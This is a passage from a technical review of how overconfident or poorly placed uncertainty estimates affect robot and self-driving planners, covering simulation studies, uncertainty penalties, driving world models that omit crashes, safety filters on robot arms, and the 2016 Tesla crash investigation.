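This allowed the researchers to set the miscalibration directly. To make the estimates overconfident, they cut the filter's assumed motion noise to 1/200 of its default value and the starting variance of the pedestrian forecasts to 1/100. To make them underconfident, they doubled the motion noise, multiplied the starting variance by five, and increased the variance of the forecasts by 20% at each step. They then compared the stated uncertainties with the real errors to check that the changes had worked.

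The table shows the results for the most crowded of three scenes.

| Pedestrian forecasts | Robot's position | Predicted risk per step | Observed collision rate | Log loss | Runs reaching the goal | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 0.09% | 4.82% | 1.04 | 88% | 47 s |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 0.04% | 5.31% | 1.16 | 47% | 47 s |
| Underconfident | Overconfident | 1.59% | 4.06% | 0.13 | 95% | 57 s |
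| Underconfident | Underconfident | 0.76% | 4.83% | 0.20 | 67% | 47 s |

The planner's collision probabilities were too low in every setting. Collisions were more than 50 times as frequent as predicted when both estimates were overconfident, and about six times as frequent even when both were underconfident. The labels in the table therefore describe the planner's inputs, not its collision probabilities.

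The observed collision rates, however, differ by little more than one percentage point. The harm from overconfident pedestrian forecasts appears mainly in the log loss, which was about eight times as high in the first row as in the third. A forecaster that always predicted the average rate of 4.82%, regardless of how crowded the scene was, would have had a log loss of 0.19, far lower than that of the fully overconfident planner. If nearly all of that planner's loss came from the steps with a collision, it had typically assigned those collisions a probability below one in a billion.

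The way collisions were measured may partly explain why such large errors in probability changed the collision rate so little. The measure counts every time step in which the centres of the robot and a person are less than 0.8 metres apart. This threshold includes a half-metre radius for the person, so some of these events would be near misses in a real corridor. Serfling and colleagues also averaged the rates over successful runs only, which excludes the worst runs. Frequent replanning probably helped too, because the robot could correct a bad forecast within a twentieth of a second.

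Overconfidence did not clearly reduce the success rate either. In this scene, the robot reached its goal in 78% of runs with default settings and in 88% when both estimates were overconfident.

The chance constraint in the paper allows a risk of 5% per step. An average collision rate of 4.82% does not show that the robot broke this limit. The average predicted risk was so far below 5%, though, that the limit can rarely have ruled out a plan. (A second equation in the paper puts the limit at 95%, apparently by mistake. If the software used that value, the limit would hardly ever have applied, and the planner's caution came from a separate penalty on predicted risk.)

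### The freezing robot and probability dilution

Roboticists call it the freezing robot problem when underconfidence makes a robot slow down or stop in a crowd that a person would walk through easily. In the simulation, changing the pedestrian forecasts from overconfident to underconfident, while leaving the position estimate overconfident, raised the success rate from 88% to 95% but made successful runs ten seconds longer. In the medium scene, the same change slowed the robot, increasing the average time from 46 to 63 seconds, but the success rate stayed at about 99% and the collision rate fell from 3.1% to 2.5%.

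If both uncertainties are too large, the predicted spread can become so wide that each individual spot looks safe, which can make the planner less cautious. This effect is known as probability dilution. Suppose a robot will pass 1 metre to the side of a pedestrian's expected position, and contact happens if the pedestrian is inside a 1 metre by 1 metre square around the robot. If the forecast is a bell curve with the same standard deviation in both directions, the predicted risk changes with that standard deviation as follows.

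| Predicted standard deviation | Predicted risk of contact | Allowed under a 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.6% | Yes |
| 0.5 m | 10.7% | No |
| 1 m | 9.3% | No |
| 2 m | 3.4% | Yes |
| 5 m | 0.6% | Yes |

If the true standard deviation is 0.5 metres, the real risk is 10.7%. A forecast that is far too narrow and one that is far too wide both put it at 0.6%, so the planner accepts the plan with either. A wide forecast is dangerous when its spread exceeds what the evidence supports. A spread of 5 metres would be correct if the pedestrian could really be anywhere in that area. The underconfident forecasts in the experiment could easily become this wide, because increasing a variance by 20% at each of 40 steps multiplies the standard deviation by 38.

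Serfling and colleagues use probability dilution to explain the last row of their results. When the pedestrian forecasts were already underconfident, making the position estimate underconfident too cut the success rate from 95% to 67%. The robot's average speed rose from 0.72 to 0.80 metres per second, and the observed collision rate rose even though the predicted risk halved.

This fits the explanation but does not prove it. The same change to the position estimate also cut the success rate from 88% to 47% when the pedestrian forecasts were overconfident. The filter's noise setting may affect the position estimate itself as well as its uncertainty, so the estimate may simply have been less accurate. Either way, a designer cannot make this planner safe just by enlarging every uncertainty.

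### Harder searches and worse plans

In the experiments described so far, the researchers chose how the predictions would be wrong. A planner that searches a learned model can also find and exploit errors that nobody introduced on purpose. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such errors exist in almost any imperfect model, but it does not prove that planners find them.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies planning with world models that predict future camera images in a compressed form. The planner searches for actions whose predicted end state is close to a goal image. It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 predicted to end closest to the goal, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. After every round of the search, the researchers ran the plan in a simulator without replanning.

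In a task called Wall, the robot has to go through a door between two rooms. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. By round 30, the planner was failing on 52% of the problems it had solved earlier in the search. Whenever the researchers could compare a working plan with the failing one that replaced it, the model gave the failing plan the lower cost.

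Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that the planner had solved earlier in the search. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, so a longer search often does little harm.

The model's predictions gave almost no indication of which plans would fail. The researchers tested how well several scores separated failing plans from working ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. Several measures designed to detect unusual predicted states reached at most 0.63. The planner had searched for a predicted future that ended at the goal, so the predicted end states of failing plans looked realistic too. These models predict one future for each plan and attach no probability to it,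 so the planner treats every forecast as certain.

On Wall, planning failed partly because some position labels in the training data did not match the images. A model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached a success rate of 82%. Replanning also helps. On Cube, it raised the success rate from 64% for a single plan to 70%.

The researchers' own remedy checks whether a plan is consistent with its predicted future. A small network estimates the total action needed to get from one predicted state to the next, and the planner adds a penalty if this estimate differs from the action in the plan. On Wall, the check raised the success rate from 39% to 76% without any change to the world model.

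Planners that follow gradients have the same problem. *CriticJEPA* (2026) explains it by writing the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as its true cost $C(a)$ minus the model's optimism $\epsilon(a)$. The direction in which the planner changes the plan is then

$$-\nabla C(a) + \nabla \epsilon(a).$$

The first term improves the real outcome, and the second moves the plan towards actions that the model scores too highly. In tests on 720 planning problems with up to 90 optimisation steps, this optimism rose from 8.6 to 16.7, and the extra steps mainly improved the predicted score.

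Errors in a learned reward cause similar problems even when a planner predicts outcomes accurately. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), the planner scored its plans with networks trained on preferences between behaviours. Searching harder lowered the true reward on all but one task. With a perfect scorer, searching harder maintained or improved the reward on all but one task, so the search itself was rarely the cause. Of the learned scorers, the planner was quickest to exploit one trained on 300 human labels.

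Not every study finds that stronger optimisation makes planners exploit the model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners on a simulated navigation task. They all overestimated future reward by about the same amount, between 2.05 and 2.19 units for ten-step plans and between 2.41 and 2.56 for thirty-step plans. A planner that combined gradients with sampling did not exploit the model more than one that used sampling alone. The shared overestimation probably came from the estimate of long-term reward, which the researchers deliberately trained to favour good outcomes.

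These results are compatible because only errors that differ between plans can mislead a planner. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) compared several action sequences from the same starting state. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, most of the prediction error was common to all the sequences. The remaining error can still matter a great deal. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) notes that in two well-known visual world models, the remaining errors depend on the action and grow with distance from the training data. The standard formulas for the optimizer's curse are therefore only a rough guide to how much a planner using such a model will overrate its plans.

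### Penalties for model uncertainty

If planners tend to choose plans where the model is wrong, giving them an estimate of where it is unsure seems sensible. PETS, an early method of this kind by Chua and colleagues (2018), uses an ensemble of five networks. It starts 20 simulated copies of the robot from the current state, each following the predictions of one network, and the planner averages their rewards. If the networks disagree, the copies spread out, and the average includes bad outcomes that only some of the networks predict. In one version, each copy keeps the same network for the whole plan, so an error that affects every step, such as a misjudged crosswind, adds up as it would in reality.

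Chua and colleagues compared four kinds of model on simulated robots. Ensembles of networks that predict a variance did best on every task except Cartpole. Single networks that predict a variance came next, followed by ensembles without variances and then single networks without them. The choice of model affected performance more than how the planner propagated uncertainty, and more elaborate propagation methods brought only minor gains. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from training a better model, and less from planning with its uncertainty.

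PETS collects new data after every trial, so it can discover and correct its mistakes. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of records cannot do this. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, dealt with that case by subtracting a penalty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ is an estimate of the model's error for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues proved that if $u$ is never smaller than the real error and $\lambda$ is large enough, no policy's estimated return under the penalised reward exceeds its true return. The agent can still visit unfamiliar states, but only if the expected gain is larger than the penalty.

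The proof depends on an error estimate that is unavailable in practice, so MOPO instead uses the largest standard deviation that any network in its ensemble predicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this substitute has no guarantee and advise a stronger penalty if it understates the error. Overconfidence directly threatens the method because a model that is wrong but predicts a small standard deviation receives almost no penalty.

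MOPO scored higher than the same algorithm without the penalty on 11 of 12 data sets recorded from simulated walking and running robots. The average scores were 36.7 with the penalty and 23.5 without it, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. Results varied widely between training runs. On the remaining data set, which included expert behaviour, the penalty lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7, while imitating the recorded behaviour scored 111.9.

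In a harder test, a policy had to run at a 30-degree angle after training on records of a four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead. The policy earned a reward of 2,530.9 with the penalty, more than the best recorded run, and 13.6 without it, far below the records' average of 866.7.

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) used a stricter rule. They trained four networks and ended an imagined episode with a large negative reward whenever the predictions of any two networks differed by more than a threshold. Without this rule, the policy's real performance often dropped after a few hundred updates on three of the four robots, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit the model. With the rule, performance rose steadily, and the predicted value never went far above the real one.

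Developers still use these penalties. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) bases its training method on *MOPO*. The 2020 experiments measured reward, however. Some of their robots could fall over, but none had to avoid an obstacle.

### When uncertainty and danger lie in different places

*Learning from World Feedback* tested an uncertainty penalty on a simulated robot crossing a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot senses them with lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. The planner compares 50 action sequences of ten steps each, and the experiment adds one of four risk terms to the planner's cost function. The first is the disagreement among the model's predictions. The second comes from a small network, trained on past collisions, that predicts whether an action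 will cause one. The other two are the smallest lidar distance along the planned path and the time until the robot comes within 0.4 metres of something. The table shows the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

| Weight of the risk term | Disagreement | Collision predictor | Lidar distance | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 4% | 12% |
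| 5 | 34% | 14% | 1% | 11% |

The disagreement penalty appears to make the robot less safe. The collision rate rose from 26% to 34%, or 16 extra collisions in 200 episodes. Some of this increase could be chance, and the paper does not report a test of the difference. The evidence that the penalty failed to help is much stronger, especially when we compare the penalty with the other three.

The paper attributes the failure to where the networks disagree. They disagree most in open areas where the training data are sparse, and little near an obstacle that the robot has already observed. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11 overall, with 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. A robot that avoids disagreement therefore leaves open space, which is safe but hard to predict, and moves towards obstacles, where its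 predictions are reliable.

Model uncertainty indicates how far the planner can trust a forecast, not whether the predicted outcome is bad. If a car is driving straight at a wall, every network in the ensemble may correctly predict the crash. Because they agree, the penalty is close to zero.

The planner's cost also limits what we can learn from the experiment about penalties like the one in *MOPO*. Apart from the risk term, the cost includes only the distance to the goal and a small penalty for large actions, so with disagreement as the risk term, the planner had no reason to avoid an obstacle that it predicted perfectly. *MOPO* adds its penalty to a reward that is already meant to describe the whole task. The experiment shows that disagreement is a poor substitute for a collision cost, but not whether adding disagreement to such a cost would help.

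The successful risk terms also had advantages that a real robot might lack. The lidar term uses a map of the obstacles' current positions, which gives the planner information that is not available to the world model. The collision predictor learned from about 50,000 labelled examples, including crashes, which are easy to collect only in simulation. According to the paper, the predictor's inputs are the robot's position, motion and action. The obstacles are placed randomly in each episode, so it is unclear how a network with those inputs could predict collisions as accurately as the paper reports.

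The ensemble had only three members, so their disagreement is a crude measure of uncertainty, and the experiment used a single small arena that the robot could only partly observe. According to the paper, uncertainty penalties work better when the robot can observe everything and its costs change smoothly. That would reconcile this result with the success of *MOPO* and *MOReL*, whose simulated robots received their full state.

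All four types of world model in the study passed a calibration test, so overconfidence in the usual sense was not the problem. A model's predictions of the next state can be well calibrated even if its uncertainty is useless as a warning of collisions.

### What simulation can isolate

The main advantage of simulation is that researchers can run the same start, goal and obstacles under every setting, so any consistent difference comes from the change they made. They can also count collisions without hurting anyone and compare each predicted probability with what happened next. Serfling and colleagues used artificial miscalibration because, with a real perception system, they could not have separated the effect of wrong uncertainties from the effect of missing a pedestrian altogether.

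Because of this control, each experiment covers only part of the path from an overconfident network to a crash. Malik and colleagues corrected the probabilities of neural networks but measured reward, not collisions. Serfling and colleagues measured collisions, but their predictions did not come from neural networks, and they scaled the uncertainty up or down everywhere at once, whereas trained networks tend to be most overconfident in unfamiliar conditions. *Learning from World Feedback* used neural networks and measured collisions, but its models were calibrated. Tian and colleagues showed that planners exploit neural world models, but those models gave no probabilities that could be calibrated.

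Wang and colleagues recommend distinguishing between evidence about a model, the plans it leads to, the resulting behaviour and real operation. Under that division, simulations can provide evidence about at most the first three.

Accidents in these experiments are also far more common than they would be on public roads. The robot in the corridor was in collision for about one time step in twenty, and the planner with no risk term crashed in a quarter of its episodes in the arena. A planner for public roads would need to distinguish a risk of one in a million from a risk of one in ten thousand. Researchers could run millions of simulated trips to measure such rates, but the results would depend on how the simulated pedestrians behave. In the corridor, pedestrians followed fixed rules that made them steer around each other and the robot. A child who runs after a ball does not follow those rules,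 so running more simulations would not add such cases to the data.

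## Tests on driving footage and physical robots

Recordings of real crashes contain behaviour that a simulator with rule-following pedestrians leaves out. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) used such recordings to test world models that predict video. These models take a camera image and a planned path for the car and generate the next few seconds of footage, so a planner can compare the videos for different paths.

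Ordinary driving data contain very few crashes, and even the dangerous situations in them almost always end safely because drivers and safety operators resolve them in time. A model trained on these data therefore gets almost no examples of dangerous situations that end badly, which the study calls survivorship bias.

### Predictions that leave out the crash

The researchers selected 100 dashcam scenes in which the car carrying the camera was about to crash. They started predictions about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Each model received the current image and the car's actual path, but no information about how other road users would move. The researchers then labelled each video by hand as a collision or not, without seeing which model had produced it.

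Vista and GEM, two published driving models, predicted few of the collisions from any starting point. The researchers' own model, trained on both routine driving and real accident videos, predicted most of them from the starting point closest to impact. The table compares the results from 0.5 seconds before impact with those for routine clips from the same collection of accident videos.

| Model | Collisions predicted in crash scenes | Collisions predicted in routine clips |
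|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% |
| Trained on accidents as well | 86% | 8% |

The test used only 50 routine clips, so 8% is four clips, and the model's long-run rate could plausibly be from 3% to 19%. On another 100 clips from nuScenes, a standard set of routine city driving, no model predicted a collision more than 1% of the time.

Vista and GEM removed the crash in several ways. Most often, the car in the video did not follow the path the researchers had specified, for example because it slowed down or stopped. Next most often, both vehicles moved at the same speed or the scene froze, so the gap between them never closed. These two changes account for nearly two thirds of the scenes for each model. In other videos, the other road user changed course or speed, or faded from view. In one scene where the car collided with a van crossing in front of it, Vista made the van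 vanish and GEM brought the car to a stop.

When the car leaves its specified path, the model is also failing to follow its input. If a planner tests continuing and the model returns the outcome of braking instead, continuing looks as safe as braking.

### Effects on the choice of path

To test choices, the researchers gave each predicted video a score:

$$R = S \cdot \frac{5T + 5P + 2C}{12}$$

Here $T$ measures the time until the car first comes within 1 metre of another road user, $P$ measures progress and $C$ measures comfort. The safety factor $S$ is 1 unless the predicted gap shrinks to half a metre or less, in which case $S$ is at most 0.5, and lower the earlier this happens.

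The progress term also depends on the model's predictions. It gives slower paths a higher score if the predicted video of the car continuing shows a close approach, and faster paths a higher score otherwise. If the model misses a conflict, the car therefore avoids the safety penalty for continuing and also earns a reward for maintaining its speed.

The first test used NAVSIM, a public benchmark built from recorded driving. The researchers chose 200 scenes in which two driving policies proposed different paths, one scoring above 0.9 on the benchmark and the other below 0.2. Choosing between the paths with Vista's predictions gave an average score of 0.637, and using the new model's predictions gave 0.783. Always choosing the better path would have given 0.959. If the chosen paths were typical of the good and bad ones, Vista's predictions led to the better path in roughly 58% to 66% of scenes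 and the new model's in 77% to 82%, compared with 50% for random choice. The benchmark also counts progress and comfort, so not every bad choice came from failing to predict a collision.

The second test used images from a research van in Wisconsin. In six trials, a person drove the van at low speed while someone pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across its path, sometimes from behind a parked vehicle. From each trial, the researchers picked five moments before the dummy began to cross and five after. At each moment, they used the models' predictions to choose between carrying on and braking, and counted the choice as correct if it matched what the driver did.

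| Model | Correct before the crossing | Correct during the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Trained on accidents as well | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The new model's three errors all came at the last moment before a crossing began, when its predictions led to early braking. In one example during a crossing, Vista's predictions gave 0.75 for carrying on and 0.59 for braking, while the new model's gave 0.06 and 0.98. In Vista's video, the dummy stayed at about the same distance although the van kept moving.

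The researchers calculated both models' choices after the trials, so neither model controlled the van. The new model could not have run live because it takes about 23 seconds to generate one video. The five moments in each half of a trial come from the same crossing, so the evidence is closer to six independent cases than to thirty. The gap between the models is still large, and it matches the errors in the crash footage.

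### Missing outcomes as a form of overconfidence

Vista and GEM rarely generate videos in which the dangerous outcome happens, and random variation around a safe ending would not produce a crash. These failures are closer to the earlier example of the pedestrian at the kerb, and to overfitting on rare classes, than to a forecast whose error bars are too narrow. That kind of forecast has roughly the right centre, so widening the error bars would include the missing risk.

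Missing data is the most plausible cause, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. The new model's training loss also gave extra weight to the parts of the image showing road users, and its accident videos came from the same collection as the test scenes, although not from the same recordings. A cleaner test would compare two versions of one model that differed only in whether their training data included accidents.

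The researchers also chose the scenes because they ended in crashes, which makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a calibrated model gives each of 100 similar scenes a 60% chance of ending in a crash, and 60 of them do. If we test the model only on those 60 and generate one video for each, about 40% of the videos will show no crash, even though the model's probabilities are right. So a low score on scenes selected this way does not prove that a model is overconfident.

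Half a second before impact, however, few outcomes are still possible. Two vehicles closing at 10 metres per second are then 5 metres apart, and hard braking would shorten the distance travelled by only about 1 metre. The models had also received the path the car later took.

Each video is a random draw from a model's predictive distribution, so the share of videos with a collision estimates the average probability the model assigned to a collision, even though the model never outputs that probability. For Vista this share was about 9%, which would be reasonable only if most scenes that looked like these ended safely. That is implausible so close to impact, so the models underestimate the danger.

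A planner can learn little from a crash-free video generated by Vista, because Vista generated one for 91% of the crash scenes and 98% of the routine clips. Seeing one should lower the planner's estimate of the odds of a crash by only about 7%. The model trained on accidents generated crash-free videos for 14% of the crash scenes and 92% of the routine clips, so seeing one from that model should lower the estimated odds by about 85%.

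The new model may err in the opposite direction. After the researchers balanced the data, crashes made up 41% of its training samples, far more than in real traffic. If one clip in 1,000 led to a crash and the model kept the rates in the first table, only about 1% of its predicted crashes would be real. A planner that braked for every predicted crash would then brake needlessly in about one clip in twelve. The tests don't show that the model is calibrated, although the researchers call it "neutral".

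### Robots that slow down when unsure

Another way to handle missing experience is to make the planner cautious wherever its model's predictions are uncertain. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues tried this on a small quadrotor and a model car in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017). Both robots had to learn from their own collisions, so the aim was to keep those collisions at low speed.

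An ensemble of networks predicted the probability of a collision from a camera image and a planned sequence of actions. The planner then used a more pessimistic figure,

$$\tilde P = \sigma(\bar f + \lambda s),$$

where $\bar f$ is the average logit, $s$ is the standard deviation of the logits, and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. If the average logit is −4, the predicted risk is 1.8%. With a standard deviation of 2 and $\lambda = 2$, it rises to 50%. The planner multiplied this probability by the square of the robot's speed, so it could still explore unfamiliar places slowly.

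Adding the uncertainty before the sigmoid matters when the predicted risk is low. Logits of −10 and −6 are far apart, but the sigmoid converts them to probabilities of 0.005% and 0.25%, so a planner that compared only the probabilities would measure almost no disagreement.

In simulation, Kahn and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from the uncertainty estimate or from general caution. They replaced the uncertainty with a constant and ran each setting five times. Small constants did not make training safer, and a large one made it safer only by making the quadrotor much worse at its task. The ensemble gave a better trade-off between safety and performance, so its estimates contained useful information about where to slow down.

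The tests on physical robots were small. The quadrotor had to fly around a single obstacle, and the researchers trained it five times with the uncertainty term and five times without. A human pilot took over when a crash was imminent, and each takeover counted as a collision. With the uncertainty term, the quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions, especially fast ones, but it took longer to approach its target speed and its final performance was worse.

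During training, the car had 13% fewer severe crashes (those above 0.6 metres per second) with the uncertainty term. The researchers ran only two experiments per setting, so this difference could easily be chance. After training, the versions with and without the term both completed almost 70% of their runs without a collision.

Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, extended the method to moving pedestrians, but only in simulation. They dropped the link to speed because stopping is not always safe, for example on a motorway. Their planner instead penalised actions whose predicted collision probability varied between networks, which steered the robot away from unfamiliar obstacles.

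The researchers trained the robot with one cooperative pedestrian and then disturbed its observations in four ways. The baseline was the same planner without the uncertainty penalty.

| Test condition | Average uncertainty | Collisions compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | Similar |
| Added noise | 0.82 | Fewer |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| 20% of observations dropped | 1.93 | Similar |
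| Position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

Uncertainty rose in all four cases, but a larger rise did not always bring a larger benefit. More importantly, uncertainty did not rise significantly when the researchers replaced the cooperative pedestrian with one who did not try to avoid the robot. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that the new behaviour may have been too similar to cooperative behaviour, since cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when they are far away, or that the uncertainty estimate may itself have been overconfident. In either case, the method detected faulty sensor data better than it detected unfamiliar human behaviour.

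### Ensembles on recorded traffic and pedestrians

A planner can also use an ensemble by trusting its most pessimistic member. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several networks to estimate how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given plan. Their planner chooses the plan $y$ that solves

$$\max_y \min_k \log q_k(y \mid x),$$

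where $x$ is the scene and $q_k$ is the estimate from network $k$. If even one network considers a plan unlike expert driving, the plan gets a low score.

The researchers compared the resulting plans with the paths of real cars in nuScenes, using 2,073 scenes from Boston and 1,189 from Singapore. The table shows the average distance between the planned and real final positions.

| Method | Boston | Singapore |
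|---|---|---|
| Single network | 8.22 m | 8.91 m |
| Most optimistic member | 7.92 m | 8.39 m |
| Average of members | 7.62 m | 8.19 m |
| Most pessimistic member | 7.45 m | 8.09 m |

The pessimistic rule did best, reducing the error by about 9% in both cities. The optimistic rule also beat the single network, achieving about two fifths of that reduction in Boston and almost two thirds in Singapore. Much of the gain therefore came from having several networks rather than from being cautious when they disagreed.

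No car followed these plans, so the test cannot show whether they would have prevented collisions. To test that, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of unfamiliar driving scenes in a simulator. Their methods outperformed all the baselines there.

Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, sent a simulated robot through recorded crowds. Three networks forecast the paths of 20 pedestrians from public data sets. When the planner treated each forecast as a single certain path, the smallest gap between the robot and a pedestrian was −0.14 metres, meaning they collided. When it included the predicted uncertainty, the smallest gap was 0.92 metres. The comparison seems to rest on one run of each kind, so it does not show how often ignoring uncertainty leads to a collision.

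The same study compared three ways of using the uncertainty, with five runs each. A chance constraint kept the robot furthest from pedestrians, at 2.25 metres on average, but the robot reached its goal in only three of the five runs. It reached its goal in every run with the other two rules. One kept a fixed margin around each pedestrian's predicted range of positions, and the other limited how quickly the robot could approach that margin.

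In a further test, Nayak and Eskandarian recorded people walking in a corridor 3 metres wide, then planned a robot's path through the recording. With two pedestrians, the chance constraint let the robot get as close as 0.18 metres to one of them, slightly below the study's safety distance of 0.2 metres. Recorded pedestrians cannot react to a robot, so a real encounter could go better or worse.

### Safety filters on robot arms

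More recent studies have used the uncertainty of world models in safety filters on real robot arms. A safety filter checks each action before the robot takes it. If the world model predicts that the action will make failure unavoidable, the filter replaces it with a safer one.

The filter misses dangers that the model fails to predict. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car whose training data never included one of the forbidden zones. When given a drive into that zone, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. As with the van that vanished in Vista's prediction, nothing in the situation supported this safe outcome.

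The UNISafe filter treats a predicted step as a failure whenever the networks in an ensemble disagree about it by more than a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using recordings of ordinary operation. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions but does not guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones.

For the physical test, a robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower without toppling it. The training data contained 720 attempts, 90 of them failures. The researchers replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had brought the tower down. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with a similar filter that ignored uncertainty. This is the largest effect of an uncertainty estimate in any of these robot tests. However, every replay came from a failed attempt, so the test could not measure how often UNISafe would disrupt an attempt that would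 have succeeded.

A simulated task with three stacked blocks gives a fuller picture. The robot had to remove the middle block from 1,000 random starting positions.

| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar situations | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Both | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The filter prevented the most failures when it avoided both kinds of danger. This helps explain why, in the simulated arena described earlier, penalising disagreement alone did not prevent collisions.

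Seo and colleagues also varied how much dangerous experience the simulated car's training data contained. They measured how well each filter separated safe states from unsafe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the data contained no dangerous examples, UNISafe scored 0.84 and the filter without uncertainty scored 0.50. After they added 500 random drives, some of which ended in failure, both scored 0.97, so the uncertainty estimate helped mainly when the data lacked dangerous examples.

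Networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe on a simulated car that entered a slippery zone and began to move 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

Their alternative measures the model's error at each step by comparing the predicted state with the state inferred from the latest camera images. Recent errors set the radius of a region around the next prediction, and the filter bases its safety estimate on the worst state in that region. When the simulated car entered the slippery zone, the errors rose sharply and the filter steered it away in time.

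Cao and Bansal then compared four filters in 480 runs on a robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful attempts with each filter under three conditions. In normal conditions, every filter rescued a significant number of the failed attempts. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the new filter rescued many. When the camera images arrived about two thirds of a second late, the new filter rescued twice as many attempts as the best older filter. The ensemble's members disagreed little in this condition, probably because each delayed image still resembled the training images.

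UNISafe was also sometimes too cautious. In a simulated task with a fragile vase, it had the fewest failures when the researchers disturbed the world model, but the networks disagreed so often that the filter kept interrupting the task, and the robot often stalled and did not finish. Because the uncertainty estimate was too high around the vase but too low on the slippery road, changing the threshold would have fixed one problem only by making the other worse.

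The new filter has a proven limit on how often the model's error exceeds the chosen radius, but the limit is loose. With the tomato task's settings, and assuming a ten-second run, the error could exceed the radius in up to about 56% of steps, and even this limit holds with only 75% probability. The proof also assumes that conditions resemble those in the calibration data. The filter is somewhat more conservative at the start of each run, but otherwise it becomes more conservative only after the model has made an error, which is too late if the first large error causes a collision.

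## Crash investigations and other incident reports

None of these experiments involved a system in public use, so evidence of whether overconfidence has hurt anyone has to come from investigations of crashes on public roads. These investigations describe wrong labels and wrong predicted paths in detail, but they rarely include the probabilities the system assigned to them. The fatal Uber crash of 2018 is the closest to a documented case of overconfidence, but the evidence suggests that the crash resulted mostly from the system's design rules.

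### The Tesla crash in Florida

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph under Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit the side of a lorry turning across its path near Williston, Florida. The Tesla's driver died. Researchers sometimes cite the crash as a case of overconfidence, saying that the software misclassified the lorry's white trailer as bright sky and could not detect that this classification was uncertain.

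This account probably goes back to a Tesla blog post. Business Insider's *The first self-driving car death may have just happened* quotes the passage in which Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer "against a brightly lit sky". DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) reported this as the camera failing to distinguish the trailer from the sky. Neither version states that the software labelled the trailer as sky or that it made any prediction with high confidence.

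The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explained the failure differently. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the car braked automatically only if its radar and camera agreed. The camera's software recognised vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends, and that set did not include the side of a trailer as a target. Engineers had designed the radar to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. NHTSA concluded that the system could not be expected to brake for crossing traffic, and found no defect.

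Other manufacturers' systems had the same limitation. NHTSA surveyed a dozen carmakers and several suppliers, and none indicated that their braking systems up to model year 2016 were designed for crossing traffic. In track tests, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to an artificial vehicle crossing its path.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator, reached a similar conclusion in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). It found that the system "was not designed to, and did not" identify the crossing truck. Tesla gave investigators data on 53 variables from the 42 hours before the crash, and the data showed no sign that the car had detected the truck as either a moving or a stationary object. The camera images they recovered did not show the crash. The public record therefore doesn't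 show how the software processed the trailer's image, so nobody can use it to check the claim about the sky.

Overconfidence could still have played a part. A network trained on the backs of vehicles might assign almost no probability to a trailer seen from the side being an obstacle, much as world models trained without crashes leave out collisions. But a better estimate of uncertainty would not have stopped this car by itself. The car would also have needed a rule to brake when uncertainty was high, but its designers had tried to avoid braking for false alarms. The radar would also have had to identify the trailer as an obstacle.

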